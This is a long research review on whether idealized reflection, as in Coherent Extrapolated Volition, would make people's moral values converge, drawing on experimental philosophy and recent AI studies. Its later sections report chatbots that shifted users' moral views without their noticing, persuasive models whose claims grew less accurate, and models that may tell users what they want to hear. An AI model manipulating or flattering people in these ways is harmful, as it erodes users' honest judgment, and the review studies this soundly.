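Answers to one of these pairs split 53% to 47%. If everyone had chosen at random, each person would have given their more frequent answer only about 60% of the time, but the actual figure was 86%. Most of the disagreement was therefore between people with fairly steady preferences and would remain if the noise were removed.

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar experiment and analyzed responses from 404 people who completed at least three of five sessions. People changed their answers to the repeated pairs about 6% to 20% of the time. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session. If people's answers varied only at random, the models from any two sessions should differ by about the same amount. Instead, the models differed more the further apart the sessions were, which suggests that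 some people had changed how they decided.

Some of these people took fewer of the patients' features into account as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what mattered to them, or they may have grown tired of comparing eight features. Idealization would remove the tiredness and keep the insight, but their choices alone don't show which of the two caused the change.

### How noise hides convergence and imitates it

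Random variation also makes other findings harder to interpret. Suppose each rating is the sum of a steady view and unrelated noise. The correlation between two rounds then equals the share of the variance that comes from differences between people's steady views. If nobody's view changed in Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment, that share was 66%, and the other 34% was noise. The table shows what a researcher would see if reflection then affected people in different ways.

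| Effect of reflection | Variance of people's views | Variance of noise | Observed standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 | 0.34 | 1.00 |
| Halves the variance of people's views | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.82 |
| Makes everyone's views identical | 0 | 0.34 | 0.58 |
| Removes the noise and leaves people's views alone | 0.66 | 0 | 0.81 |

Even if people came to agree completely, the spread of their ratings would shrink by less than half. If their ratings only became steadier, people would seem to converge about as much as if their views had really drawn together.

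Noise can also look like moderation. If the two ratings correlate at 0.66, people who rate a dilemma three points above the average will rate it only about two points above a week later, even if they haven't thought about it. This is why the Dallas researchers needed a control group that started at the same extremes.

Idealization should remove most of this noise, because a rested, attentive person who considered a case many times could average it out. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's experiment, the correlation rose to 0.74 between the second and third rounds. People may have been settling on stable views, though the less careful participants may also have dropped out. But averaging helps only if a person's answers vary around a steady view. Carlsmith's Bob, whose preferred way of reflecting changes with the weather, may not have one. Someone who thinks two patients have almost equal claims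 to a kidney may waver because the right description of their values is a tie.

### Differences between cultures and within them

If upbringing causes a disagreement, people raised in different places should answer differently, and the disagreement might disappear in an idealization where everyone had grown up together. Experimental philosophers dispute how common such differences are.

In *Philosophical Intuitions Are Surprisingly Stable Across both Demographic Groups and Situations*, Knobe argues that people's answers to philosophical questions vary surprisingly little with their culture, gender, age or circumstances. His claim allows for disagreement within each group. In one international survey, participants read about a universe in which earlier events determine everything that happens. Overall, 47% said that someone there could have free will and 53% said that nobody could, with about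 the same split in every region of the world.

Knobe also revisits the Gödel and Schmidt case, where the 2004 study found a large difference between American and Hong Kong students. When he pooled that study with later ones, which used several cases about names, Western participants gave the answer corresponding to the thief 56% of the time and Asian participants 45% of the time. The disagreement within each group was much larger than the difference between the two groups.

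Passing moods seem to matter even less. Researchers once reported that foul smells and bitter drinks make people's moral judgments harsher. Knobe cites a meta-analysis of 51 studies, with 5,102 participants, in which a small effect of disgust disappeared after a correction for journals' preference for positive results. The bitter-drink experiment had 57 participants. A replication with 1,137 participants found an effect that was close to zero and in the opposite direction.

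In *Demographic Differences in Philosophical Intuition*, Stich and Machery (2021) answer an earlier paper in which Knobe made much the same case with 30 studies, and they accuse him of cherry-picking. They list 100 studies that do report differences between groups, with more than 93,000 participants even without the three largest. They point out that the studies of group differences that failed to replicate came from two provocative papers, and that they knew of no attempt to replicate the cross-cultural studies that support Knobe.

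Their list gives no effect sizes, so it shows that group differences are common but not that they are large. It also counts personality and thinking style as demographic differences, and Knobe never denied that these matter. For example, 42% of the people who did worst on a test like the bat-and-ball puzzle thought free will was impossible in the universe described above, compared with 63% of those who did best.

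In *Difference and Robustness in the Patterns of Philosophical Intuition Across Demographic Groups*, Knobe replies that many of the differences are real, but that the same studies reveal even more striking similarities. He also suggests that morality might be an exception, because parents talk to their children about morality and religion but hardly ever teach them what to think about bizarre cases of knowledge. For idealized values, this concession may matter more than the rest of the dispute, since much of Knobe's evidence is about knowledge, free will and language. But some of it is about morality. Researchers compared men's and women's answers to 14 cases, including the trolley problem and the violinist, and found a difference in only one, which wasn't a moral case.

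Even if Knobe is right about morality too, similarity across cultures is evidence only against local upbringing as the cause of a disagreement. A limit that all people share would have the same effect everywhere. Knobe notes that people in many cultures are susceptible to framing, in which wording affects their choices between equivalent options. He also suggests that a question can divide people in every culture because two mental processes pull each person in opposite directions. If one of those processes is a mistake, idealization could end even a worldwide disagreement.

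### Missing facts and contradictions

Factual ignorance is the clearest example of a limit that idealization removes. Researchers can also reduce it, and sometimes people then change their behavior, as when students ate less meat for years after one talk. But if Smyth is right that factual beliefs are often excuses for existing attitudes, people may still disagree once they know the facts.

An idealized person would also notice contradictions in their beliefs, but noticing a contradiction doesn't determine which belief to give up. Knobe describes an experiment about "Universe A", where earlier events determine everything. When asked whether anyone there could be fully morally responsible for their actions, most participants said no. Other participants read about Bill, who lives in Universe A and killed his wife and children, and most said he was fully responsible.

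Someone who accepts both answers has to change one. They may keep the general principle and decide that Bill doesn't deserve to suffer for his crime, or keep their judgment about Bill and go on believing in deserved punishment. Either change is logically consistent. An idealized person would have many other beliefs to consider, and these might favor one revision. But people who begin with different beliefs might have good reason to revise in different directions, and they would then disagree about punishment more than before.

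### Whether order would still matter

If the order of arguments influences people only because they forget the early ones, a perfect memory would remove the effect. But forgetting probably doesn't explain the order effects in the trolley experiment, because participants had to remember only one earlier case for about a minute. If they adjusted their second answer to fit their first, a better memory could even make the effect stronger.

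The order in which someone hears arguments can affect their final view even if they forget nothing. Suppose one argument moves a person's view halfway from its current value to 1, and another moves it halfway to 0. Someone who starts at 0.5 and hears the first argument first goes to 0.75 and then to 0.375. In the opposite order, they go to 0.25 and then to 0.625. Repeating the arguments doesn't remove this effect. If the person keeps alternating between them, their view ends up switching between 2/3 after the first argument and 1/3 after the second.

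A person could keep the order of two arguments from affecting their conclusion by hearing both before weighing them together. Ideal Bayesians in effect do this with evidence, since their final probabilities depend on the total evidence and not on its order. But this works only if hearing an argument doesn't change the standards the person uses to weigh it. After reading the corrupting novel, Carlsmith's altruist would weigh everything, including the case for not reading it, as an egoist.

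Any process that takes in arguments one at a time may remain path dependent, however good its memory. An idealizer with enough computing power could simulate every order (3,628,800 for ten arguments) and compare the results. This would reveal path dependence without removing it, and if the endpoints differed, the idealizer would still need a rule for combining them.

### Weighing one value against another

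More information might not settle a disagreement. Participants split 53% to 47% over one pair of kidney patients, even though they all saw the same facts. The first patient would gain 10 years of life, had waited five years and had one elderly dependent. The second would gain 20 years, had waited three years and had no dependents. The two also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards.

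Keswani and colleagues represent such choices with a standard formula. The log odds that a person chooses patient A over patient B are the sum, over all features F, of β(F) × (A(F) − B(F)), where A(F) and B(F) are the patients' values on that feature and β(F) is the weight the person gives it. Information about the patients can correct A(F) and B(F), but it doesn't determine what β(F) should be. If only years of life and years of waiting mattered, a person would choose the first patient if they gave a year of waiting more than five times the weight of a year of life, and the second if they gave it less.

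Moral realists can reply that people can discover the correct weights too. If there is a fact about how much waiting matters, a fully informed person would know it, and two people who knew it would no longer disagree about it. Ordinary facts might also change people's weights. For example, someone might care more about waiting after learning what five years of dialysis are like.

This reply shows that such conflicts might end, but it gives little reason to expect that they will. People would need some way to recognize the correct weights, and they could disagree about that too. Professional philosophers know the arguments about eating meat far better than most people, and they are still almost evenly divided. For a patient person, a conflict over weights is therefore more likely to last than a conflict over facts.

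### Agreement that further thought could dissolve

People who hope for convergence have a reason to look for artifacts in disagreement, but the same three steps apply to agreement.

Shared heuristics are one way a consensus could be an artifact. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's disease problem, the wording determined whether most participants chose the gamble. A survey that used only one wording would have found a majority for whichever option that wording favored. If people everywhere respond to wording like this, even a worldwide consensus could depend on how the question was phrased.

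Conformity is another possible source of artifacts. Discussion brought the views of people in Boulder closer together but moved them away from those of people in Colorado Springs. The Warsaw study suggested that training may have a similar effect. Stich and Machery describe research by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, who gave a case like Gettier's to 950 professors, 75 of them philosophers. The philosophers' judgments differed dramatically from those of the other professors and of 224 people without advanced degrees. One of Starmans and Friedman's hypotheses is that studying philosophy creates an "echo chamber".

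Vague wording also helps people agree. Nearly everyone might accept that a kidney should go to the patient who would benefit most, until someone asks whether benefit means more years of life or better ones. Other agreements last only because people haven't explored what their views imply, as when two people both accept the principle about Universe A and both condemn Bill.

These possibilities matter for the convergent morality thesis, which says that the extrapolated wishes of a sizable fraction of all possible minds would roughly match each other and ours. Someone can accept it without being a moral realist, because it is only a prediction about where reflection leads. Its supporters can point out that people often reach new moral conclusions through arguments that would have persuaded their earlier selves. People also tend to defer to intelligent people who have thought about a question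 for longer, which makes sense if longer thought leads everyone toward the same conclusions.

These signs of convergence have at least three possible explanations. Reflection might lead many kinds of minds to the same values. It might do so only for human beings, because of peculiarities that aliens wouldn't share. Or the convergence might hold only at some levels of sophistication and disappear later. CEV would work if either of the first two explanations were true, but not if the third were.

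The third possibility, that reflection makes people's values more alike at first and less alike later, is plausible. Beginning cooks become more alike as they learn not to burn the onions, but later one may take up French cooking and another Thai. Early moral reflection might likewise remove errors that everyone can recognize, such as contradictions and false beliefs, and leave differences that don't rest on errors. People with completely different aims can also agree about means. A society that ultimately cared only about paperclips and one that cared only about staples might both forbid theft, because theft would get in the way of production.

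The following table applies the three steps to each kind of finding. The confidence levels are rough judgments, and all would be lower for galaxy Joe.

| Finding | Likely mechanism | What happens when the mechanism weakens | Verdict for a patient, well-informed human | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People change their answers from week to week | Inattention, fatigue, near ties | Answers were slightly steadier by the third round | Mostly an artifact | Fairly high |
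| People disagree because of factual errors | Missing information | Facts change some choices, but often few opinions | The errors would go; the disagreement might not | High about the errors, low about the disagreement |
| People contradict themselves | They don't compare their judgments | They become more consistent when they see cases together | An artifact, but which belief gives way is open | High about the contradiction, low about the outcome |
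| Order influences judgments | Forgetting, fitting later answers to earlier ones, changed standards | Brief reflection made no detectable difference | Could go either way | Low |
| People weigh values differently | Different priorities | Philosophers remain divided after decades | More likely to last than to disappear | Moderate |
| People agree on general principles | Vague wording, unexplored implications | A concrete case can reverse the majority's answer | Some of the agreement would dissolve | Moderate |
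| Members of a group agree | Conformity, shared training | Separate groups can move in opposite directions | Partly an artifact | Moderate |
| Cultures agree | Shared needs, shared heuristics, good reasons | Little evidence | Unclear | Low |

### When the limit is part of the value

The procedure has difficulty with parental love. Knobe remarks that it would hardly be surprising if researchers found that people in all cultures think parents have a greater duty to their own children than to strangers. This partiality comes partly from a human limit, since people can know only a few others well and become attached to those whom chance has put near them. A fully informed self would know every child as intimately as its own, so a parent's special love looks like an artifact by the first two steps.

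The third step doesn't settle the matter. Suppose some parents look after a neighbor's child for a year and come to care for that child almost as much as for their own. Their partiality has weakened along with the limit, but few of them would conclude they had been wrong to favor their own child before, in the way Fred was wrong about the box. They might say their child matters to them because of the years they have spent together, and nobody can spend those years with every child, so the limit is part of what they value.

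An attachment can even begin with a mistake and survive its correction. Suppose a couple learn that ten years ago a hospital switched their baby with another. They first loved the child they took home because they falsely believed she was their biological daughter. They would probably go on loving her, and would not regard this as a failure to take in the facts.

The procedure can predict that idealization would remove an attitude without showing that removing it would be an improvement. A useful test is whether people disown the attitude once they understand where it comes from. Fred wishes he were free of his hatred of Steve, but most parents don't wish to be free of their love for their children. CEV's condition that we were more the people we wished we were therefore supports keeping the love, while its condition that we knew more might dissolve it, so CEV needs a rule for which condition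 takes priority. Railton's theory handles this case more easily, because an adviser who cared equally about every child could still want the actual parent to favor their own.

If partiality survives, it limits how far people's wishes can converge. Ann and Ben may agree that parents should put their own children first. But if their children need the same kidney, each parent will want it for their own child. They might both accept a waiting list as a fair compromise, but at least one of them would still prefer a different outcome.

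## Studies that could tell artifacts from lasting features

Artifacts are often hard to tell from lasting features because researchers have seldom followed the same people through increasing amounts of reflection. One project did this in 2018, though only for minutes at a time, and the difficulties it had can help anyone planning a longer study.

### Quick answers and slow ones

The University of Oxford and Ought, a research organization, wanted AI to predict judgments that take people a long time, such as whether a defendant is guilty. AI systems learn from examples, but each example might take someone five hours to produce, as Ought's *Predicting Slow Judgments* points out. Evans, Stuhlmüller and colleagues (2018), in *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments with Machine Learning*, therefore tried to predict slow answers mostly from quick ones. They were also motivated by safety, arguing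 that an AI that imitates human decisions is promising only if it imitates the decisions people make after deliberating.

Volunteers gave the probability that each statement was true. Some statements, such as "a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kilograms", called for rough estimation. People had 15 seconds to answer these, then 60 more to change their answer, then another 180. Other statements were claims about American politics that professional fact-checkers had already rated. People could search the web for these, and the three periods lasted 30, 90 and 360 seconds.

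| Task | People | Questions | Answers | Median questions per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimation | 619 | 2,379 | 18,577 | 5 |
| Political fact-checking | 594 | 1,769 | 7,974 | 5 |

Slow answers were more accurate than quick ones, but by less than Evans and colleagues had hoped. The researchers also struggled to distinguish differences between people from noise. On the estimation task, they couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants were equally skilled and differed only in luck. A statistical method that ignored who was answering predicted slow answers about as well as any other method. The researchers concluded that their data were unlikely to be a good test of such predictions.

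This result is discouraging for idealized extrapolation, because CEV has to extrapolate each person's wishes from that person's own starting point, and researchers here could hardly extrapolate from individual starting points across four minutes of arithmetic. *Predicting Human Deliberative Judgments*, a set of slides about the project, also warns that a system trained to match quick answers may do well on slow ones at first and later diverge from them.

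Many of the project's participants started near 50% and grew more confident with time, some towards "true" and others towards "false". Answers to a question can therefore move apart for the first few minutes, even when the question has a correct answer, simply because people become less undecided. The project's code repository, *Predicting Slow Judgments*, includes the data, so anyone could check how often this happened.

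Evans and colleagues recommend tasks that reward longer thought, many more answers from each person, practice questions to reduce noise, and richer answers than a single probability. They would also record the steps people take, such as web searches. Their method does not require questions that have a correct answer. They also asked researchers how useful various papers were for their own work, which is closer to a value judgment, but they collected too few replies to use.

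### Five designs and what each side should predict

A good design makes people who expect convergence and people who expect lasting disagreement commit themselves to different results in advance.

| Design | Prediction if values converge | Prediction if disagreement lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Double the amount of reflection several times | Differences between people's steady views shrink with every doubling | They may shrink at first, but then level off |
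| Give people the same arguments in random order | The gap between the orders fades | The gap persists, or it fades while people go on disagreeing |
| Weaken one limit at a time | People disagree less as their memory, information or consistency improves | People make fewer errors but disagree about as much |
| Ask people to judge a change before and after it happens | People who move closer to others accept the change both times | People disown changes that brought them closer, or endorse changes that drove them apart |
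| Use the same procedure on questions with known answers | People agree on the right answers and, perhaps more slowly, on values | People agree on the right answers but not on values |

Doubling the amount of reflection at each stage is more informative than adding equal amounts, because later arguments may have less effect than earlier ones. In process B of the urn model, each halving of an early difference takes about twice as long as the one before. At every stage, people should answer two versions of each question so that the researcher can separate steady views from noise.

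An experiment on the order in which people hear arguments has to continue after everyone has heard all of them. It should also let people choose some of their own reading. Someone who first hears the case for eating meat may go looking for more arguments on that side, and a fixed reading list would hide this effect.

Researchers could weaken one limit on reflection at a time. They could give some participants searchable notes on every argument they have come across, so that forgetting matters less. Other participants could send factual questions to an independent fact-checker, or use software that shows them pairs of their own answers that seem to conflict.

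Carlsmith's altruist expects a novel to corrupt her but would be grateful for it afterwards. A study can address cases like hers by asking people to judge a change both before and after it happens. Before the study, participants read a description of the procedure and say whether they would trust it whichever direction it moved them. They also predict that direction. Months later, they say whether they accept the change. A change that someone would have trusted beforehand and still accepts later has the best claim to be an improvement by that person's standards. If they accept it only afterwards, it could be an education or a corruption, and their answers can't show which. The predictions can also be used to test London and Mohseni's reflection principle.

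Researchers can test the procedure itself on questions with known answers. Kazeev and Phan observe that CEV presupposes accuracy and competence, which people can check against external facts today, while nobody can check CEV's output this way. If people follow a procedure for months and still disagree about a question that the evidence settles, their disagreement about values under the same procedure tells us little. If they agree on a wrong answer, the procedure can evidently produce consensus that the evidence doesn't support.

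### A worked protocol

One study could combine all five designs in a little over a year. Its main question would be how much weight to give people not yet born compared with people alive today. Participants would answer two sets of ten choices a few days apart, such as whether to save 100 people this year or 300 people a century from now. Random slips in one set are unrelated to slips in the other, so the covariance between the two scores estimates how much steady views vary from person to person.

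Researchers recruit 2,400 people for this question and expect 1,600 to finish. They recruit another 1,200, and expect 800 to finish, for a question with a known answer, which is whether the defendant in a real criminal case was guilty. The researchers change the names and leave out the DNA test that later settled the case, but the file contains enough other evidence for a careful reader to work out the answer. Everyone spends two hours a week on the study for 32 weeks:

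- In weeks 1 to 4, participants study eight arguments for one side. A coin flip determines which side each person starts with.
- In weeks 5 to 8, they study eight arguments for the other side, so that everyone has now met the same sixteen.
- In weeks 9 to 32, they read what they like and exchange written objections with a new partner each week. The partner disagrees with them but started with the same side. If partners had started with different sides, the two halves might become more alike merely by influencing each other.
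- From week 9, a random half of those on the main question get searchable notes, a random half get the fact-checker and a random half get the consistency software. A separate coin flip decides each, so some people get all three aids and others get none.

The researchers measure views at the start, after 8, 16, 32 and 64 hours, and again six months later. They also follow up people who drop out, since those who leave one half may differ from those who leave the other. Paying the participants who finish $20 an hour would cost about $3.1 million.

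The researchers fix their decision rules before anyone enrolls. The rule for order uses the gap between the two halves of the sample, measured in standard deviations of people's initial views. Suppose the gap is 0.3 at hour 16, when everyone has met the same arguments. If it halves with each doubling of reflection, it will be about 0.075 at hour 64, and if early differences are permanent, it will still be 0.3. With 800 people in each half, the standard error of the gap is 0.05. A measured gap above 0.21 at hour 64 is at least ten times as probable if the gap is permanent as if it is halving, and a measured gap below 0.16 is at least ten times as probable if it is halving. The researchers count anything in between as unresolved. If either hypothesis is exactly right, they will reach the correct verdict about 96% of the time. If the gap at hour 16 is below 0.2, the study is too small for them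 to learn much about order.

The researchers test for convergence by measuring the variance of steady views. If it falls by at least a fifth from hour 16 to hour 32, and again from hour 32 to hour 64, people are still converging. If the change from hour 32 to hour 64 is close to zero and the data rule out a fall of a fifth, people have stopped converging for now.

The aids are harder to evaluate because each comparison is a difference between two gaps, with a margin of error of about 0.2. The study could detect an effect if searchable notes removed nearly all of a 0.3 gap, but probably not if they reduced it by a third.

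These verdicts tell us little unless the criminal case works as a check, with most people who consider it reaching the right answer whichever side they heard first. If they do, and the other participants' views about future people level off while they still disagree, that would be strong evidence that patient, well-informed people would go on disagreeing about future people. But if those views later return to their starting points within six months, the researchers would have measured the effect of taking part in a study, and they should not treat the views participants held at hour 64 as considered views.

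### Conversations that change people's minds

Most of this money pays for participants' time, and good discussion partners for thousands of people are hard to find. AI systems could serve as partners cheaply. Recent experiments show that conversations with AI change people's moral views, but much of that change looks like persuasion.

For *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), Lyu, Kim and colleagues built two chatbots on GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, one that argued from moral rules and one that argued from consequences. They randomly assigned 124 people to discuss 20 dilemmas with one of the chatbots. Afterwards, the two groups differed by 0.90 standard deviations in their inclination to follow rules and by 0.98 in their inclination to judge by consequences. Two weeks later, when participants judged the dilemmas again on their own, the differences were still 0.53 and 0.73.

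Lyu and colleagues take this persistence as a sign that people had internalized the arguments. Perhaps they had, but random assignment determined which arguments those were. Anyone who extrapolated these people's values from their later answers would also be extrapolating the influence of the chatbot's instructions. The natural next step is to have everyone talk to the other chatbot too. If the groups' answers then converged, their earlier difference would have been due to hearing only one side. If the groups still differed according to which chatbot they had talked to first, this would be evidence that early influences can have lasting effects on moral views.

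In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), 53 people rated how immoral various acts were, from 1 to 9. A chatbot then argued for leniency on acts a person had rated above 5 and for strictness on acts they had rated below 5. Ratings that started high fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0, and were 6.8 two weeks later. Ratings that started low rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then to 4.7, although only 26 people contributed to that comparison.

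The chatbot pushed everyone towards the middle of the scale, but a researcher who didn't know the instructions might well conclude that reflection had brought people's values together. Participants found this chatbot no more convincing than one that avoided moral topics, and Teng and colleagues infer that they did not notice the influence. That inference is shaky, since people can notice an attempt to persuade them without finding it convincing. A better test would be to tell participants about the instructions and ask whether they want to keep their new ratings.

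Information can persuade people without improving their knowledge. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Of eight strategies, telling a model to provide facts and evidence worked best, moving opinions by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for a simple instruction to be persuasive. But methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate. A month after conversations with one of the models, 36% to 42% of the immediate effect remained. Participants may have felt they were meeting CEV's condition that we "knew more", even though some of what they had learned was false.

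The models in those experiments had instructions to persuade. In *DeliberationBench*, Hewitt, Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026) studied models that acted as ordinary discussion partners. They proposed testing whether the models' influence resembles reflection by comparing opinion changes after AI conversations with those on the same 65 proposals in earlier Deliberative Polls. The 4,088 participants discussed either a set of proposals or, in a control group, travel. Average opinions tended to move in the same direction as in the polls, but the control group showed no such pattern.

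The AI conversations did not affect the spread of opinion as the polls did, however. On a scale from 0 to 10, its standard deviation rose by about 0.1 after the AI conversations, while it had fallen by 0.13 in the polls. The evidence for the increase is weak, because the difference from the control group could be due to chance (p = 0.07). The distance between Democrats and Republicans fell by 0.31 in the polls and hardly changed after the AI conversations. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may tell users what they want to hear, which a political opponent is less likely to do.

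Their test is a sensible start, but it has the same weaknesses as Deliberative Polls. An AI that matches the polls changes people's views as a weekend of balanced discussion does, and in Dallas most of that change had disappeared ten months later. The six models also had strikingly similar effects, perhaps because they all conveyed the same good reasons, or because their developers had trained them on much the same text.

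### AI in group deliberation

An AI that asks questions has less room to persuade people than one that supplies arguments. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, gave 1,173 Americans a short briefing on a policy, such as work requirements for Medicaid, the public health insurance program for people on low incomes. Then, for seven minutes, some talked to a neutral chatbot that asked what they knew, what they were assuming and how an opponent might reason. Others answered similar questions in writing, and a control group watched an unrelated video. Everyone then discussed the policy online in groups of three.

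| Before the discussion | Changed their rating before the discussion | Average change by the end (7-point scale) | Change in distance between a group's most extreme members during discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Talked to the chatbot | 30.1% | 0.73 | −0.56 |
| Answered questions in writing | 23.0% | 0.76 | −0.45 |
| Watched a video | 17.4% | 0.79 | −0.37 |

By the end, people's views had changed by about the same amount and in the same direction in all three conditions. The chatbot mostly made the change happen sooner. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to speed up reflection with AI, because it suggests that seven minutes of good questions can replace part of a group discussion without changing the views people reach. Studies of chatbot persuasion also need this kind of comparison, since a chatbot that steered people would probably have changed their final views. But everyone stopped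 after about half an hour, and the distances in the last column are within groups of three. As in Boulder and Colorado Springs, members of each group could have moved closer together while the groups moved apart.

Other systems help a group find a common position. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine uses one language model to draft statements from participants' opinions and another to predict which drafts they will endorse. Participants then criticize the result, and the system revises it. According to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026), people preferred its statements to those of human mediators more than 56% of the time. *Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* (2026) reports that groups were less divided afterwards, so the process changed some opinions as well as finding wording that people could accept. It also reports that the revised statements gave minority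 views more than proportional weight.

The values in such a statement come from the participants, but the system has searched for whatever they would agree on. People may endorse it because they now want the same thing, or because its wording lets each of them read it differently. Researchers could check which by asking the group to apply the statement to ten concrete cases. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also describes an objection from the critic Volpe that optimizing for consensus may conflict with deliberation itself. The conflict is direct in a study of convergence, because a tool designed to produce agreement can't fairly test whether reflection produces it.

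### Simulated people

With AI mediators, people still have to read, write and come back, and *Habermolt* (2026) identifies human attention as the remaining bottleneck. It proposes that AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. If a simulated Ann reasoned as the real Ann does, a researcher could simulate a century of her reflection in an afternoon and present the same arguments to her in every order.

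So far, simulations have only partly captured what people think today. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, gave a language model a two-hour interview and survey answers from each of 1,052 Americans. The current version of the research uses Claude Opus 5.5, which correctly predicted 72.8% of people's answers to unseen questions from a standard social survey. Always choosing the most popular answer would have been right 59.3% of the time, and people themselves gave the same answer two weeks later 79.5% of the time.

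Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, had much less success with new questions, on topics from hiring algorithms to luxury goods. They built simulations from people's answers to over 500 earlier questions and compared them with the real people on 164 outcomes. The simulations scored 0.748 for individual accuracy, on a scale from 0 to 1, but a model given no information about the person scored 0.734. The average correlation between people and their simulations was only about 0.20. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) makes the same point about predictions of personality, where a model may achieve a low average error only by predicting what people are generally like.

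Two of the remaining distortions would be especially misleading in a study of idealized values. Simulated people differ from one another less than real people do, so a simulated population may seem close to consensus before it has reflected at all. In economic games, simulated people also behave more like textbook rational agents, who choose whatever earns the most money. When a simulation of a generous person keeps money that the person would share with a stranger, it misrepresents that person's values. Sharing the money isn't an error that better reasoning would correct, so it would be a mistake to treat this change as a first step of idealization.

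A stricter test would use the protocol for future people. Before the study begins, researchers would give a model everything each participant has said and ask it to predict that person's views after 64 hours. They would compare its predictions with two simple rules, one saying that nobody will change and the other that everyone will move by the average amount. Evans and colleagues tried something similar with a few minutes of reflection and the much weaker AI of 2018. A model that clearly beat both rules would have learned something about how particular people reflect. Until one does, a simulation of Ann reflecting for a century mostly shows how the model reasons when given her biography.

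### Models that think longer

Researchers can also study the moral judgments of the models themselves, since it is easy to make a model reason for longer. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) had five models from different companies each judge 100 moral scenarios with reasoning mode on and off. Reasoning changed 1% to 9% of a model's verdicts and 9% to 19% of the labels, such as "utilitarian", that models gave to their own reasons. Kneer and colleagues suspect that people's reflection works in much the same way.

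The models disagreed about 21 scenarios when they answered instantly. On these, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed without reasoning and 6.7 agreed with it. This increase is weak evidence that reasoning makes models converge on moral questions. Madur selected these scenarios because the models disagreed, so random variation alone would tend to raise agreement on them. Across all 100 scenarios agreement barely changed, so the models must have lost some agreement on the other 79. The models also differed widely in how much they reasoned. Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose verdicts hardly changed, used an average of only 33 tokens (word fragments), while Qwen3.5 used 2,639.

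Longer reasoning may do more to align a model's actions with its judgments. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) describes two models that sometimes acted against their own moral views. Asking them to consider what was at stake before acting moved their choices towards those views more than an unrelated task of the same length did. As with people, becoming more consistent in this way need not make models agree with one another.

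Models' moral verdicts still depend heavily on how researchers ask the question. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that four models' verdicts were fairly robust to superficial changes in a story but much less robust to changes in the format of the question, such as whether the model had to give its verdict before or after its explanation. In *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* (2025), pairs of models debated 1,000 everyday conflicts from an online forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and the rules of the debate influenced the outcome. GPT-4.1 initially cleared the person asking in about 80% of cases, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in just over half. The models often agreed immediately, and in some of the other cases one or more of them gave way in later rounds.

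When models do agree, shared training is an obvious explanation. Models often make the same mistakes on questions with known answers. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 questions with known outcomes. The models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, so they tended to be wrong about the same questions in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both got a test question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 42% of the time in one large collection of results, compared with about 13% by chance. More accurate models had more errors in common. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that different models also often give strikingly similar responses to open-ended requests, which have no right answer.

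A standard formula shows how little evidence such agreement provides. If n models have equally large errors with a correlation of ρ, their average is as informative as the average of n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent models. With a correlation of 0.78, three models are as informative as about 1.2 independent ones, and adding more models cannot raise that number above 1.3. Nobody can calculate this correlation for moral judgments without an answer key, but there is little reason to think that models learn ethics from more varied sources than they use for forecasting.

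A more revealing experiment would train copies of one model to start with different values, then have them all reason about the same arguments for increasing amounts of time. Lyu and colleagues gave models different values more crudely, through instructions. If copies that began far apart repeatedly reached the same conclusions, in several model families trained on different text, shared training would be a less convincing explanation. This would be some evidence for the convergent morality thesis, which is about many kinds of minds. Supporting CEV would still require evidence about people, because the models would not have started with people's values.

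### What no design can reach

Researchers could extend these studies by continuing the protocol for ten years, improving the aids and testing simulations against people who had reflected for longer. With each extension, they would learn more about patient, well-informed people. But a simulation that correctly predicts people's views after ten years of reflection has been tested only for those ten years. If someone then runs it for a thousand years, there are no real people's views to check it against, and a pattern like process C's, where views draw together and later separate, might begin in year eleven.

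Limits on intelligence are harder to study than limits on time. Searchable notes help people with something they already try to do, but galaxy Joe thinks with concepts that no participant has. An AI might one day use such concepts and claim that they are what Joe would have wanted. To test that claim, a researcher would have to get Joe to understand the concepts, and then decide whether his views still represent those of the Joe who agreed to take part in the study.

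An experiment also can't establish which procedure for reflection is the right one. The protocol gives people equal numbers of arguments on both sides and partners who disagree with them. Someone else might prefer solitary meditation, or a year spent caring for people who are dying. Researchers could assign people to each of these and find out whether they end up with the same values. If they don't, the researchers can ask people which procedure they trust, but the answers may depend on which one they just went through.

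The definition of CEV, which Leibo and colleagues quote in full, is meant to settle this by requiring that our wishes be "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated, interpreted as we wish that interpreted". A survey can record those wishes, but if half the participants want to be extrapolated by argument and the other half by experience, more data will only measure the split more precisely, not show which half to follow.
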